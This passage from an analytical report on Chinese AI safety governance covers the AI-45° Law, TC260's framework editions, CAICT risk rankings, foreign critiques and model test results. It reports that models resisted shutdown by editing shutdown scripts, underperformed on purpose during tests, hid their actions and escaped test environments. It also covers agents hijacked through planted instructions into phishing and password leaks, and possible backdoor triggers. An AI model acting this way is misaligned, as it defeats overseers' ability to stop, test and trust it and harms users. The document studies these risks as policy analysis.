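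Huo, the official from the NDRC centre, praised the "45-degree law" at the CnAISDA plenary as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. This is the clearest official endorsement of the law at any of these meetings, but it came from a Chinese official at a Chinese event. Concordia AI's detailed account of the session includes no similar praise from a foreign speaker. Huo did not announce a rule or standard based on the law.

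The session's main product was a revision of the voluntary company commitments that CAICT first issued in December 2024. Five more companies signed, including the telecommunications firm ZTE, bringing the total to 22. They agreed to take part in international discussions and to improve their assessment of misuse in high-risk situations. The new text refers to risks in "frontier fields" without defining them, and drops the earlier version's references to AI agents and embodied AI (such as robots). CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, which Concordia AI found too general to show what any one company does.

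Zhou presented the laboratory's work at a different plenary, on scientific frontiers. He proposed five levels of artificial general intelligence with matching safety standards. A level-four system, for example, would surpass 99 percent of human experts in many fields, and the standard would require it to be able to reflect on its own conduct as it evolved. His proposal is more specific than the AI-45° Law because it links safety requirements to levels of capability, but it leaves open how a tester would establish that a system's reflection was good enough.

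He also announced SafeWork, a collection of safety projects that included SafeWork-R1, the risk framework, a training platform and research on formally verifying code written by AI agents. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, sees these projects as attempts to put the AI-45° Law into practice. They were more useful to foreign researchers than a slogan, because researchers can test and criticise a published threshold or training method.

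### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

The conference's main diplomatic text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), has thirteen points, most of them about innovation, infrastructure, data and access. The tenth point contains the principal safety measures. It calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and different rules for different categories and levels of risk. It also calls on countries to share information about threats, prepare for emergencies, spend more on making AI safe and understandable, protect training data, and explore ways to trace AI services so that misuse is easier to investigate.

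Elsewhere, the plan says that governments should regularly assess the AI they use in public services such as hospitals and schools, and that open-source communities should have technical safety guidelines. It also says that national and international standards bodies should work faster on standards for *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "security" and Geopolitechs as "safety".

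The plan goes further than the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, notably on emergencies, open-source safety and the sharing of test results. Its section on capacity building proposes platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments. If Kenya accepted a Chinese test of a medical chatbot, for instance, it would not need to repeat the test. That could help countries with few specialists.

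Mutual recognition works only if both countries want to test for the same risks. A foreign regulator worried about loss of control would learn little from a certificate based on China's national standard for generative AI, which does not list that risk. The plan does not specify which risks the shared tests would cover.

The conference's main document has the same main weakness as the 2023 Initiative. It sets no thresholds, assigns no agency to test models, and does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. It omits the red lines and early-warning thresholds from IDAIS and CnAISDA and does not mention catastrophic harm. It also omits the laboratory's best-known ideas, the AI-45° Law and inherently safe AI, although the conference was in the laboratory's own city and a government official had praised one of the two ideas on stage that day.

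The plan's legal status is also weak. The conference issued it, not the central government, and Concordia AI could find no public body responsible for carrying it out. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a China Daily column, describes the plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the plan's published text names no partners and has no signatories. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations met at WAIC, which gave China an audience for the plan, but their attendance is not evidence that they agreed to it.

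Even the hosts gave its safety provisions little attention. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) highlights "bold experimentation", technology transfer and lower technical barriers, but leaves out the testing system, emergency response and mutual recognition of assessments.

### How Xinhua told the story

On 1 August 2025, four days after WAIC closed, Xinhua Silk Road, a state news agency's service for readers interested in China's Belt and Road programme, published its article on the AI-45° Law. Dai Linlin begins the article with students at the laboratory inventing trick questions for chatbots, such as a request to describe the nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa. She then recounts Zhou and Lu's appearances in Venice and Singapore, which she describes as contributing a "Chinese solution" to the world.

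According to the article, nearly 100 large models had gone through the laboratory's testing platform, and the laboratory had trained staff from more than 200 important companies in Shanghai. It also led a centre for evaluating medical AI that worked with over 30 of the city's hospitals. If these figures are right, the laboratory is a significant provider of testing and training. They are evidence of demand for its services in China, but they do not show whether people abroad accept the AI-45° Law.

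Dai also links the law to an "Oriental philosophy" of dynamic balance between security and performance, but cites no philosopher, text or tradition. Zhou's Chinese name for the idea includes the word "balance", but the technical parts draw on Judea Pearl's work, Anthropic's policy and the IDAIS red lines. The law is Chinese in that Chinese scientists wrote it, but calling it the product of an Eastern philosophy hides how much they had learned from foreign colleagues.

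The national label also makes the principle harder to endorse abroad. Engineers in Brazil or Germany can test whether safety keeps pace with capability regardless of where the principle came from, but once state media present agreement as support for "Chinese ideas", foreign scientists who like the principle have a reason to be careful about saying so.

Dai claims that the AI-45° Law and inherently safe AI "sparked positive responses in the international community" and consolidated "a broad consensus on AI safety governance". The two people she quotes, Zhou and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, both work in Shanghai. She does not name any foreign scientist, company, institute or government that responded, or describe what any of them said.

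### Attendance, citation and adoption

The claim of positive responses could mean that foreign specialists listened to the laboratory's researchers, referred to the researchers' ideas in their own work, or changed what they do because of those ideas. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Records show that Lu took part in international meetings in three cities and that leading foreign scientists came to an IDAIS meeting his laboratory helped to host. Attracting scientists such as Hinton and Russell, who have many other invitations, is an achievement and suggests that they regard the laboratory as a worthwhile partner on AI safety. Their attendance is not evidence that they accept the AI-45° Law and its diagonal line, since a person can sign a statement about red lines while thinking the law too vague to use.

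To cite the law or the risk framework, a foreign author would have to name it and engage with it, even if only to disagree. Xinhua did not support its claim with a passage from the Singapore Consensus or from a paper by a foreign group. The Venice statement, the excerpt from CnAISDA's Paris document and the Action Plan do not name either concept. This omission is significant because the laboratory's own researchers, fellow network members or host government had influence on those texts. It is weaker evidence about foreign research in general, where someone may have cited the work without Xinhua noticing.

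The Tsinghua University page describes the laboratory's risk report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". Adoption is the most demanding test. An institute could adopt the framework by using its yellow lines to grade a model, or by adding its self-replication test to the institute's own procedures. Reading the report, inviting its authors to speak or thanking them for it would not be enough. The page names no institutions, so outsiders cannot ask them what they did with the report.

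Two organisations have obvious connections with the framework, but neither connection is good evidence for the claim. Concordia AI, which is partly based in Singapore, helped write both the framework and the technical report. CnAISDA is a Chinese network to which the laboratory belongs. Independent adoption would mean that an institute outside this group had tried the framework and kept using it. The claim is unproven, but the laboratory or the university could settle the question by naming such an institute and supplying a published test.

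## The state's own risk frameworks, September 2024 to autumn 2026

It should be easier to check whether the Chinese government has adopted the AI-45° Law or inherently safe AI than whether anyone abroad has. If either had become national policy, official bodies would probably have written it into their own documents on AI risk. They produced many such documents between September 2024 and September 2026, but few of those documents are binding on developers.

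| Document | Who issued it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, three editions, 2024 to 2026 | TC260, under CAC guidance | Advisory guidance |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | CAICT, with company signatories | Voluntary promise |
| Emergency-response guideline, September 2025 | TC260 | Practice guideline |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | National legislature | Law, with no new duties for developers |
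| Report on AI safety, November 2025 | CAICT | Research and advice |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, economic planning agency and industry ministry | Government policy |
| Standard on the safety of AI agents | Still in drafting in September 2026 | Mandatory once in force |

Of these texts, the Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank but the least content on safety. On 28 October 2025 the legislature revised the 2017 law for the first time and added Article 20, on AI. The article contains only commitments by the state, which will support AI research, help to provide data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in a chapter on supporting cybersecurity and creates no binding obligations for AI developers.

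Some Chinese lawyers want the state to go much further. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led work on one of the unofficial model laws, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or use of an extremely dangerous AI technology. In the same essay, summarised by AI Safety in China, he concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

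### Three editions of the framework

The detailed guidance comes from TC260, which released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice.

The first edition divided risks into those inherent in AI and those that come from its use. Later editions add a third class, which TC260 translates as "secondary" or "derivative" risks. If an AI tutor teaches a child a date it has made up, for example, the risk is inherent. If a pupil uses the tutor to write a computer virus, the risk comes from its use. If schools dismiss their teachers because they have the tutor, the risk is secondary.

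| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; secondary | The same three, with separate sections on agents and robots |
| Main additions | First edition | Principles for grading risks and for trustworthy AI | A regulatory sandbox and a scheme for managing agents |
| Loss of control | A possible danger from advanced systems | A growing concern | A governing principle, with examples of misbehaviour by existing models |

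The 2025 edition kept the structure of the first but classified risks more finely, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) describes a move from a static list of risks to a method covering the whole life of an AI system. Sheehan and Singer found that the framework's drafters were also more worried than before about people abusing open-source models.

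According to Xinhua, the organisations that drafted edition 3.0 included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. The regulator's staff therefore helped write the text as well as approve it, so the framework is better evidence of official thinking than its advisory status might suggest.

### Loss of control in edition 3.0

In the preface to edition 3.0, TC260 says AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own improvement. The committee considers it an open question whether people will be able to foresee and control how fast and in what direction the technology develops. One of the five governing principles is to prevent loss of control through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

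A boxed text describes things that models have reportedly done already. Some refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to carry on with a task. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no model or company. It concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust the tests they pass.

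Deception of this kind was one of the five red lines that the IDAIS scientists drew in Beijing in March 2024. Edition 3.0 treats it as a known problem, but the principles do not make it a red line. Instead, they call for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) and for research into guidelines on catastrophic risk that everyone could accept.

The framework also splits loss of control among its three classes. It lists a model deceiving its testers as an inherent risk, alongside a model making up facts. An agent attacking a computer network to complete a legitimate task is an application risk. AI escaping human control altogether is a secondary risk, a class that also covers damage to social structures and the environment. This division is a sensible way to assign work, because a developer can retrain a deceptive model while a network operator has to keep out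 a rogue agent. But the three dangers could well be stages of a single event, and a regulator who manages each class separately may not see how one leads to the next.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and open models

The first edition warned that AI could make it easier to produce biological and chemical weapons. The preface to edition 3.0 mentions neither kind of weapon and concentrates on cyberattacks and on digital failures that spread into the physical world.

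TC260 describes three ways AI disrupts cybersecurity. People without technical skills can launch complex attacks using instructions in ordinary language. Defences that look for known patterns stop working against attacks that adapt. And an agent may launch an attack that nobody asked for. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect sales figures that are behind a password. The agent might break in to get them, even though the company never intended an attack.

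In an arms control white paper of 27 November 2025, the State Council's information office wrote that risks from combining AI with dual-use (civilian and military) chemicals were becoming more prominent. This appears to be the first central government policy document to raise the subject explicitly, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues contain no similar warning about AI. China had recently helped to host a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and the newsletter suggests that the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to the workshop.

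TC260's framework treats open and closed models more even-handedly than most participants in the debate do. It lists the weaknesses of both in one paragraph, without ranking them. People can remove, weaken or get round an open-source model's safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. With a closed model, the company alone designs the safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users cannot adjust them.

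The paragraph matters less in practice than the scope of China's binding rules. Those rules apply mainly to companies that provide AI services, and exempt research and the publication of open models, according to a group of Chinese experts writing in *Science* (as summarised by AI Safety in China). The group included staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both publish open-weight models, but it recommended more caution with the most advanced open models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse.

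TC260 also counts foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, since they can cut off supplies of chips and software. This risk is hardly inherent in the ordinary sense, because it comes from other countries' trade policies rather than from the models themselves. The committee's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to take sides, according to a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. The term *anquan* is broad enough to cover all of this. A foreign government that endorsed the framework for its passages on deceptive models would also endorse China's case against American trade policy.

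### What the framework asks of developers

Edition 3.0 has separate guidelines for people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. It says companies should include safety at every step, from design to withdrawal from service. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that checks would combine company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

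How well this works depends on whether anyone can carry out the checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same broadcast that China still lacked regular specialist testing in several areas, including poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's guardrails. A company could follow the framework and still find no qualified outsider to confirm that its guardrails work.

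The committee grades risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A weak chatbot in a nuclear power station might need stricter safeguards than a more capable one that recommends films. OhmyNews reports that there are five levels and that more detailed rules for each industry will come later. The framework also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision and, under certain conditions, are not liable for mistakes.

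The longest appendix is about agents. OhmyNews compares its approach to the way a company manages its staff. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When an agent is taken out of service, the operator should cancel its credentials and shut down any of its processes that are still running. For an agent that orders office supplies, this could mean setting a spending limit, requiring a manager's signature for large orders, and removing its access to the company's bank account when it is no longer used.

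These controls are good against error and theft but weaker against the behaviour described in TC260's own boxed text, because an agent that has broken out of its test environment is no longer in a system that checks its identity or requires a signature. An earlier 90-page TC260 report on agents has the same emphasis. According to AI Safety in China, it dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also recommended limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

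### A plan for emergencies

In August 2024 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, said that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 published the emergency response part on 22 September 2025, as a practice guideline for companies that provide AI services.

The guideline covers three kinds of incident. *Content security* incidents involve illegal or harmful output, including advice on hacking. *Data security* incidents include leaks and poisoned data. *Cyberattacks* are attacks on the AI service itself, such as tampering with a model or flooding it with requests. A company assigns each incident one of four levels, based on the importance of the service or data, the loss to business and the harm to society. Level 1, the most serious, includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive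 personal data is level 2.

Companies should form response teams, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs and outputs. When something goes wrong, they should contain it, for instance by suspending the service, and notify the regulators of significant incidents. Afterwards they should investigate the cause and update their plans.

AI Safety in China notes that the guideline does not mention loss of control. If an agent copied itself to an outside server, the company's response team would therefore have to decide whether this was a data leak, a cyberattack or neither, and suspending the service would not stop the copy. Still, a company that has practised shutting down a service and telephoning the regulator is better prepared for an escaped agent than one that has not. Adding loss of control to the guideline as a fourth kind of incident would be fairly easy.

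### Standards and company promises

TC260 now has an AI safety working group, WG9, which Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory reportedly chairs. At WG9's meeting in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If Zhou does chair the group, a leading proponent of building safety in from the start can influence national standards by setting its agenda, though in a group of this size he cannot simply write his laboratory's ideas into them.

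When the first national standards on generative AI were finalized in 2025, AI Safety in China found that they still dealt with current harms rather than the emerging risks of frontier AI.

Agents are the subject on which China is most likely to move from advice to binding rules. The government's May 2026 policy tells developers to improve their control over agents, and says users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. A mandatory standard would change the legal position more than any of the three framework editions, which companies can ignore without breaking the rules.

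Until then, much depends on what companies do voluntarily. Signatories of the December 2024 AI Safety Commitments promised to set up safety teams, test their models (including by red-teaming), protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and cannot do. The promises resemble those that Western companies have made, and CAICT's involvement gives them some official weight. But there is no penalty for breaking them, and outsiders still cannot tell which companies have kept them.

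### How urgent is loss of control?

Official bodies rank AI risks differently. CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, published a report on 24 November 2025 that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. Severe risks that current systems already show get high priority. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do limited damage. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence gets "medium-low" priority because CAICT thinks it is unlikely in the near term, though it accepts that the harm would be very severe. For this risk, it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

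The ranking depends heavily on how one combines the factors. Suppose, for illustration, that a data leak has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given year and does 1 unit of damage, while loss of control has a 0.1 percent chance and does 10,000 units. The expected damage is 0.5 units for the leak and 10 for loss of control, so loss of control would rank higher despite being much less likely. CAICT's third factor would lower the ranking of loss of control. A danger from immature technology is usually also unlikely in the near term, so the method comes close to marking it down twice for the same reason.

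CAICT's approach is defensible because nobody knows the true probability of losing control of an advanced system, and a ministry that ranked risks by multiplying guesses could justify almost any budget. CAICT can measure present dangers. Alongside the report, it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two high-risk and nine medium-risk. Its evidence on loss of control was much thinner. To illustrate the risk of AI becoming self-aware, it cited AI agents that had communicated in a non-human language, which is routine for computers.

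AI Safety in China found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the report, although CAICT's president had publicly warned about them that July. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests tend to look for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests check whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

The CAC sounded more worried nine months later. Outlook India reported that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments, bypass safety limits and attack real-world systems. AI Safety in China reported in its 10 September headline that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and "AIxBio" risks, meaning dangers where AI meets biology. Wang's reported remarks concern only loss of control, so the evidence that officials are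 newly alarmed about biology is weaker.

The two statements come from different bodies and concern different risks, so the contrast between them is not simply a change of mind in Beijing. CAICT's low ranking was for a future system with something like a will of its own, whereas Wang was talking about test incidents of the kind described in edition 3.0. Those incidents still weaken CAICT's conclusion, because its ranking rested on low likelihood and immature technology, and models that have already broken out of test environments are evidence against both. Applied consistently, CAICT's method would now give at least this form of loss of control a higher priority.

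The security services have other priorities. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks in an article for *China Cyberspace*, the CAC magazine that also published Zhou Bowen's criticism of developers. According to a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the first risk was to political security, from hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare, in that order. The list did not include AI escaping human control. A foreign reader would get a very different idea of what China fears from AI depending on which of the two articles they saw.

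Experts with official connections can go further than officials on AI safety. A report for the CAC-organised World Internet Conference in November 2025, co-led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the use of models in an emergency. AI Safety in China noted that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions did not mention AI safety.

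### The laboratory's ideas in the official texts

Edition 3.0 does not mention the AI-45° Law or inherently safe AI in its preface, five governing principles, list of inherent risks, or chapter and appendix titles, where one would expect to find an idea that the whole framework rested on. Xinhua links the first two editions to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is older than the AI-45° Law. The newsletter's summaries of the Cybersecurity Law article, the emergency guideline and CAICT's report do not mention the laboratory's concepts either.

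TC260 includes a system's intelligence among the factors that determine its risk level, so a more capable system may need stronger safeguards, which is similar to the AI-45° Law. Both the committee and the laboratory say that poor training can leave a model without a proper grasp of safety rules. The committee's advice to consider safety from the design stage onwards is also close to what Zhou calls "make safe AI", though the same advice is common in many fields of engineering.

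The framework differs from the laboratory's ideas on two points. TC260 repeats the formula of equal emphasis on development and security, but in the same sentence makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), a priority the AI-45° Law does not set. The laboratory also promotes AI that is inherently safe, while the committee assumes that technical flaws in AI are unavoidable. The committee uses *neisheng* (内生), the laboratory's word for built-in safety, to name a category of built-in dangers. The foreign ministry has used that meaning internationally. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to AI's "inherent and secondary risks" the day after the framework came out, ETV Bharat reported.

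Equal emphasis on development and security is therefore a national position, and the AI-45° Law is one laboratory's interpretation of it. Official praise, such as Huo Fupeng's at WAIC in 2025, has not given the AI-45° Law legal force. It would most likely gain that force through technical standards. For example, a mandatory standard for agents could require developers to repeat their safety tests each time an agent gains a significant new ability, which would put much of Zhou's principle into practice even if the standard didn't mention the 45° angle.

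## How foreign analysts judged the Chinese positions, and what tests of Chinese models showed, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, Chinese officials, scientists and companies had published enough about AI safety for foreign analysts to start arguing over whether they meant it. Test results can show whether Chinese models became safer as they became more capable, which is the goal of the AI-45° Law, and how they compare with American models, but they can't show anyone's intentions.

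### The case that the concern is genuine

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, drew on the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. China Media Project, which disagrees with him, quotes him as finding "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. The pledge closely follows promises that developers from around the world made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

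AI Frontiers also cites the rank of the people involved, among them Andrew Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. The assumption is that such people would not keep warning about catastrophic risks if the leadership objected. That is plausible, but a government can tolerate warnings much more easily than it can act on them.

The evidence from shared methods is stronger. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in 2025, it used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed Chinese work converging with British and American work in both the risks studied and the methods. The laboratory tested models for deception and self-replication, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to satisfy the censors, because neither is among the 31 risks in China's national standard for generative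 AI.

AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a mixed record. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 pledge but did not join the second round in July 2025. AI Frontiers also concludes that Beijing gives frontier safety a lower priority than AI development and economic growth, and it regards CnAISDA as an opportunity that has so far produced little action. This evidence suggests that the scientists' concern about safety is real, the companies' is doubtful, and the state's is real but secondary to other goals.

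### Political control as a safety goal

Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that analysts like Singer have mistaken shared vocabulary for shared aims. His first reason is that the party wants AI as a source of national strength, which limits what companies and scientists can do, whatever they personally believe. His second is that parts of the state's idea of safe AI are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the national standard, so Colville infers that they understood "safety" in the pledge in the standard's sense, which puts political security first.

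He supports this with sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. The questions check whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that a public artwork can be a form of terrorism or extremism. China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

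*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) summarises a larger test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English, and calculated how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 percent in Chinese, and an updated version released four months later scored 25.7 percent. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the bias came from the model weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

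Political training may also make models less safe in the ordinary English sense. The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike sells protection against such vulnerabilities, and it tested only one model, but the result suggests that a developer could improve a model's score on the Chinese standard while making the code it writes easier to attack.

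A year later, the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC) reached a conclusion close to Colville's. HRIC (2026) cites research that found Chinese technical standards increasingly treat departures from party-approved narratives as a "content security" risk.

The usual reply is that a government can want a chatbot that both avoids discussing the Tiananmen massacre and stays under its operators' control. The third edition of TC260's framework shows concern about models that deceive testers and resist shutdown, which has little to do with censorship, so Colville's evidence doesn't show that the concern about loss of control is fake. It does show that a company must by law pass political tests before launching a chatbot in China, while no binding rule requires it to test for loss of control.

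### The security case in *Red Lines*

Daniel Remler, who had worked on AI policy at the US State Department, wrote *Red Lines* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes the Communist Party can use any capability a Chinese model has, because a 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation to support intelligence work and no company can refuse the party. He also warns that once a developer publishes a model's weights, Iran, North Korea or a criminal gang can use the model too, without any decision by Beijing. He wants analysts to assess what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American model does it better.

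He concludes that China's AI rules are "an instrument of political control" and are not about safety as Westerners understand it. As evidence, he cites references to social order and supply chains in the second edition of TC260's framework. He leaves out passages that count against his conclusion, which Sheehan and Singer found in the same edition and which cover loss of control and weapons.

His evidence about the models is harder to dismiss. One test asks models harmful questions about biology and counts how often they refuse. When some Chinese developers moved to reasoning models, refusals almost disappeared:

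| Developer and model family | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hunyuan | 98% | 6% |
| ByteDance, Doubao | 96% | 7% |
| MiniMax | 34% | under 1% |

Remler reports that the rates recovered after public benchmarks showed they had collapsed. He infers that developers patch their models to match published scores instead of building safety into them. Zhou Bowen makes nearly the same complaint about the industry. The recovery also shows that companies respond when outsiders publish bad results, which is a good reason to publish more of them.

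Remler sometimes claims more than his evidence supports. He writes that Chinese developers have "done nothing" about biological risks, but he also reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking now refuse most harmful biological questions. He says that models become more aligned with party ideology with every generation, but his clearest evidence is the pair of DeepSeek scores. Two models newer than the updated DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking (around 25 percent) and an Alibaba model (around 14 percent), did not score higher.

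He also leaves most questions about uncontrolled AI to other researchers, because that danger is not specific to Chinese systems. *Red Lines* therefore makes a strong case for testing Chinese models, but it can't settle whether Chinese experts are sincere about loss of control. His account of the party's power does support the sceptics, however. A government that can compel companies to assist its spies could also compel them to test for self-replication, and the fact that it hasn't suggests that it puts other goals first.

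CNAS's technology programme says its purpose is to secure "America's edge in emerging technologies", so it has an interest in how readers see Chinese competitors. The Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* (文化纵横) emphasised this interest when it published a translation of the report in September 2026. Its introduction calls the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and says the report's real use is to lobby for action against China, but it does not address the refusal rates Remler reported.

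In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint congressional report with similar concerns. The committee found that the risks were growing as Chinese models became more capable, and that the models' behaviour could differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare trigger. But the claim is hard to disprove, because a good test result could always mean the tester missed something. The committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, so its concern is commercial as well as technical.

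### Concordia AI's risk scores

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025 to test models repeatedly in the same way. The first report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It assessed cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, but not political content.

For each danger, a model gets a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well it refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation or stays honest. A Risk Index combines the two, rising with capability and falling with safety. Suppose, as a simplification, that the index were capability multiplied by 100 minus the Safety Score. A model with 40 for capability and 80 for safety would get 40 × 20 = 800. If its successor scored 60 for capability and still 80 for safety, the index would rise by 50 percent, to 60 × 20 = 1,200. To bring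 it back to 800, the developer would have to raise the Safety Score to about 87.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of that first report, gives the rise in the highest index that any model had reached over the previous year:

| Danger | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

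These figures are running maximums, so they cannot fall, and a single careless release can raise them. They describe the riskiest models on the market and give little information about the typical one.

The trends for individual developers are more informative, because the developer mattered at least as much as the country. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. Cyberattack, biological and chemical risks rose early and then fell back for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from an American model, Elon Musk's Grok.

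Capability grew quickly in some areas. The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and four models beat human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory procedures. Safety was very uneven:

| Safety test | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology questions (SciKnowEval) | 40% refused more than 80% of them | 35% refused fewer than half |
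| Harmful biology questions (SOSBench-Bio) | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Harmful chemistry questions (SOSBench-Chem) | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| 31 ways of getting round safeguards (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| Honesty (MASK) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resisting attempts to get round their safeguards. Open-weight models were about as capable and as safe as closed ones overall, though they scored lower on biological risks.

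Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released that May, found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can recognise a request for help with a nerve agent and reward the model for refusing. Loss of control depends on what a model does unprompted, perhaps only when it detects no monitoring. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early indicator, since a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or what it has done. But a model that answers honestly in a test may still behave dishonestly during a long task.

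Version 2.0 of the platform followed at WAIC on 19 July 2026. Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The rise was much larger than in the first report and came two months after the finding that misuse safeguards were improving. Both findings can be true, because safeguards can improve while capability grows faster. A severalfold rise in an index doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become several times more likely, and the two reports can be compared directly only if they use the same tests and formula.

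Concordia AI has its own interests, since it wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory and depends on good relations with Chinese institutions. But its most prominent comparison favours two American companies, which makes national bias unlikely. Remler trusts its work enough to use its cyber scores, produced with the British Inspect software, in his own charts, so the two sides of the argument about China's sincerity are partly using the same data.

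### What the American and British governments found

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In the September 2025 tests that Remler cites, CAISI checked whether attackers could hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material that the agents read. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow these instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malicious software and gave away passwords.

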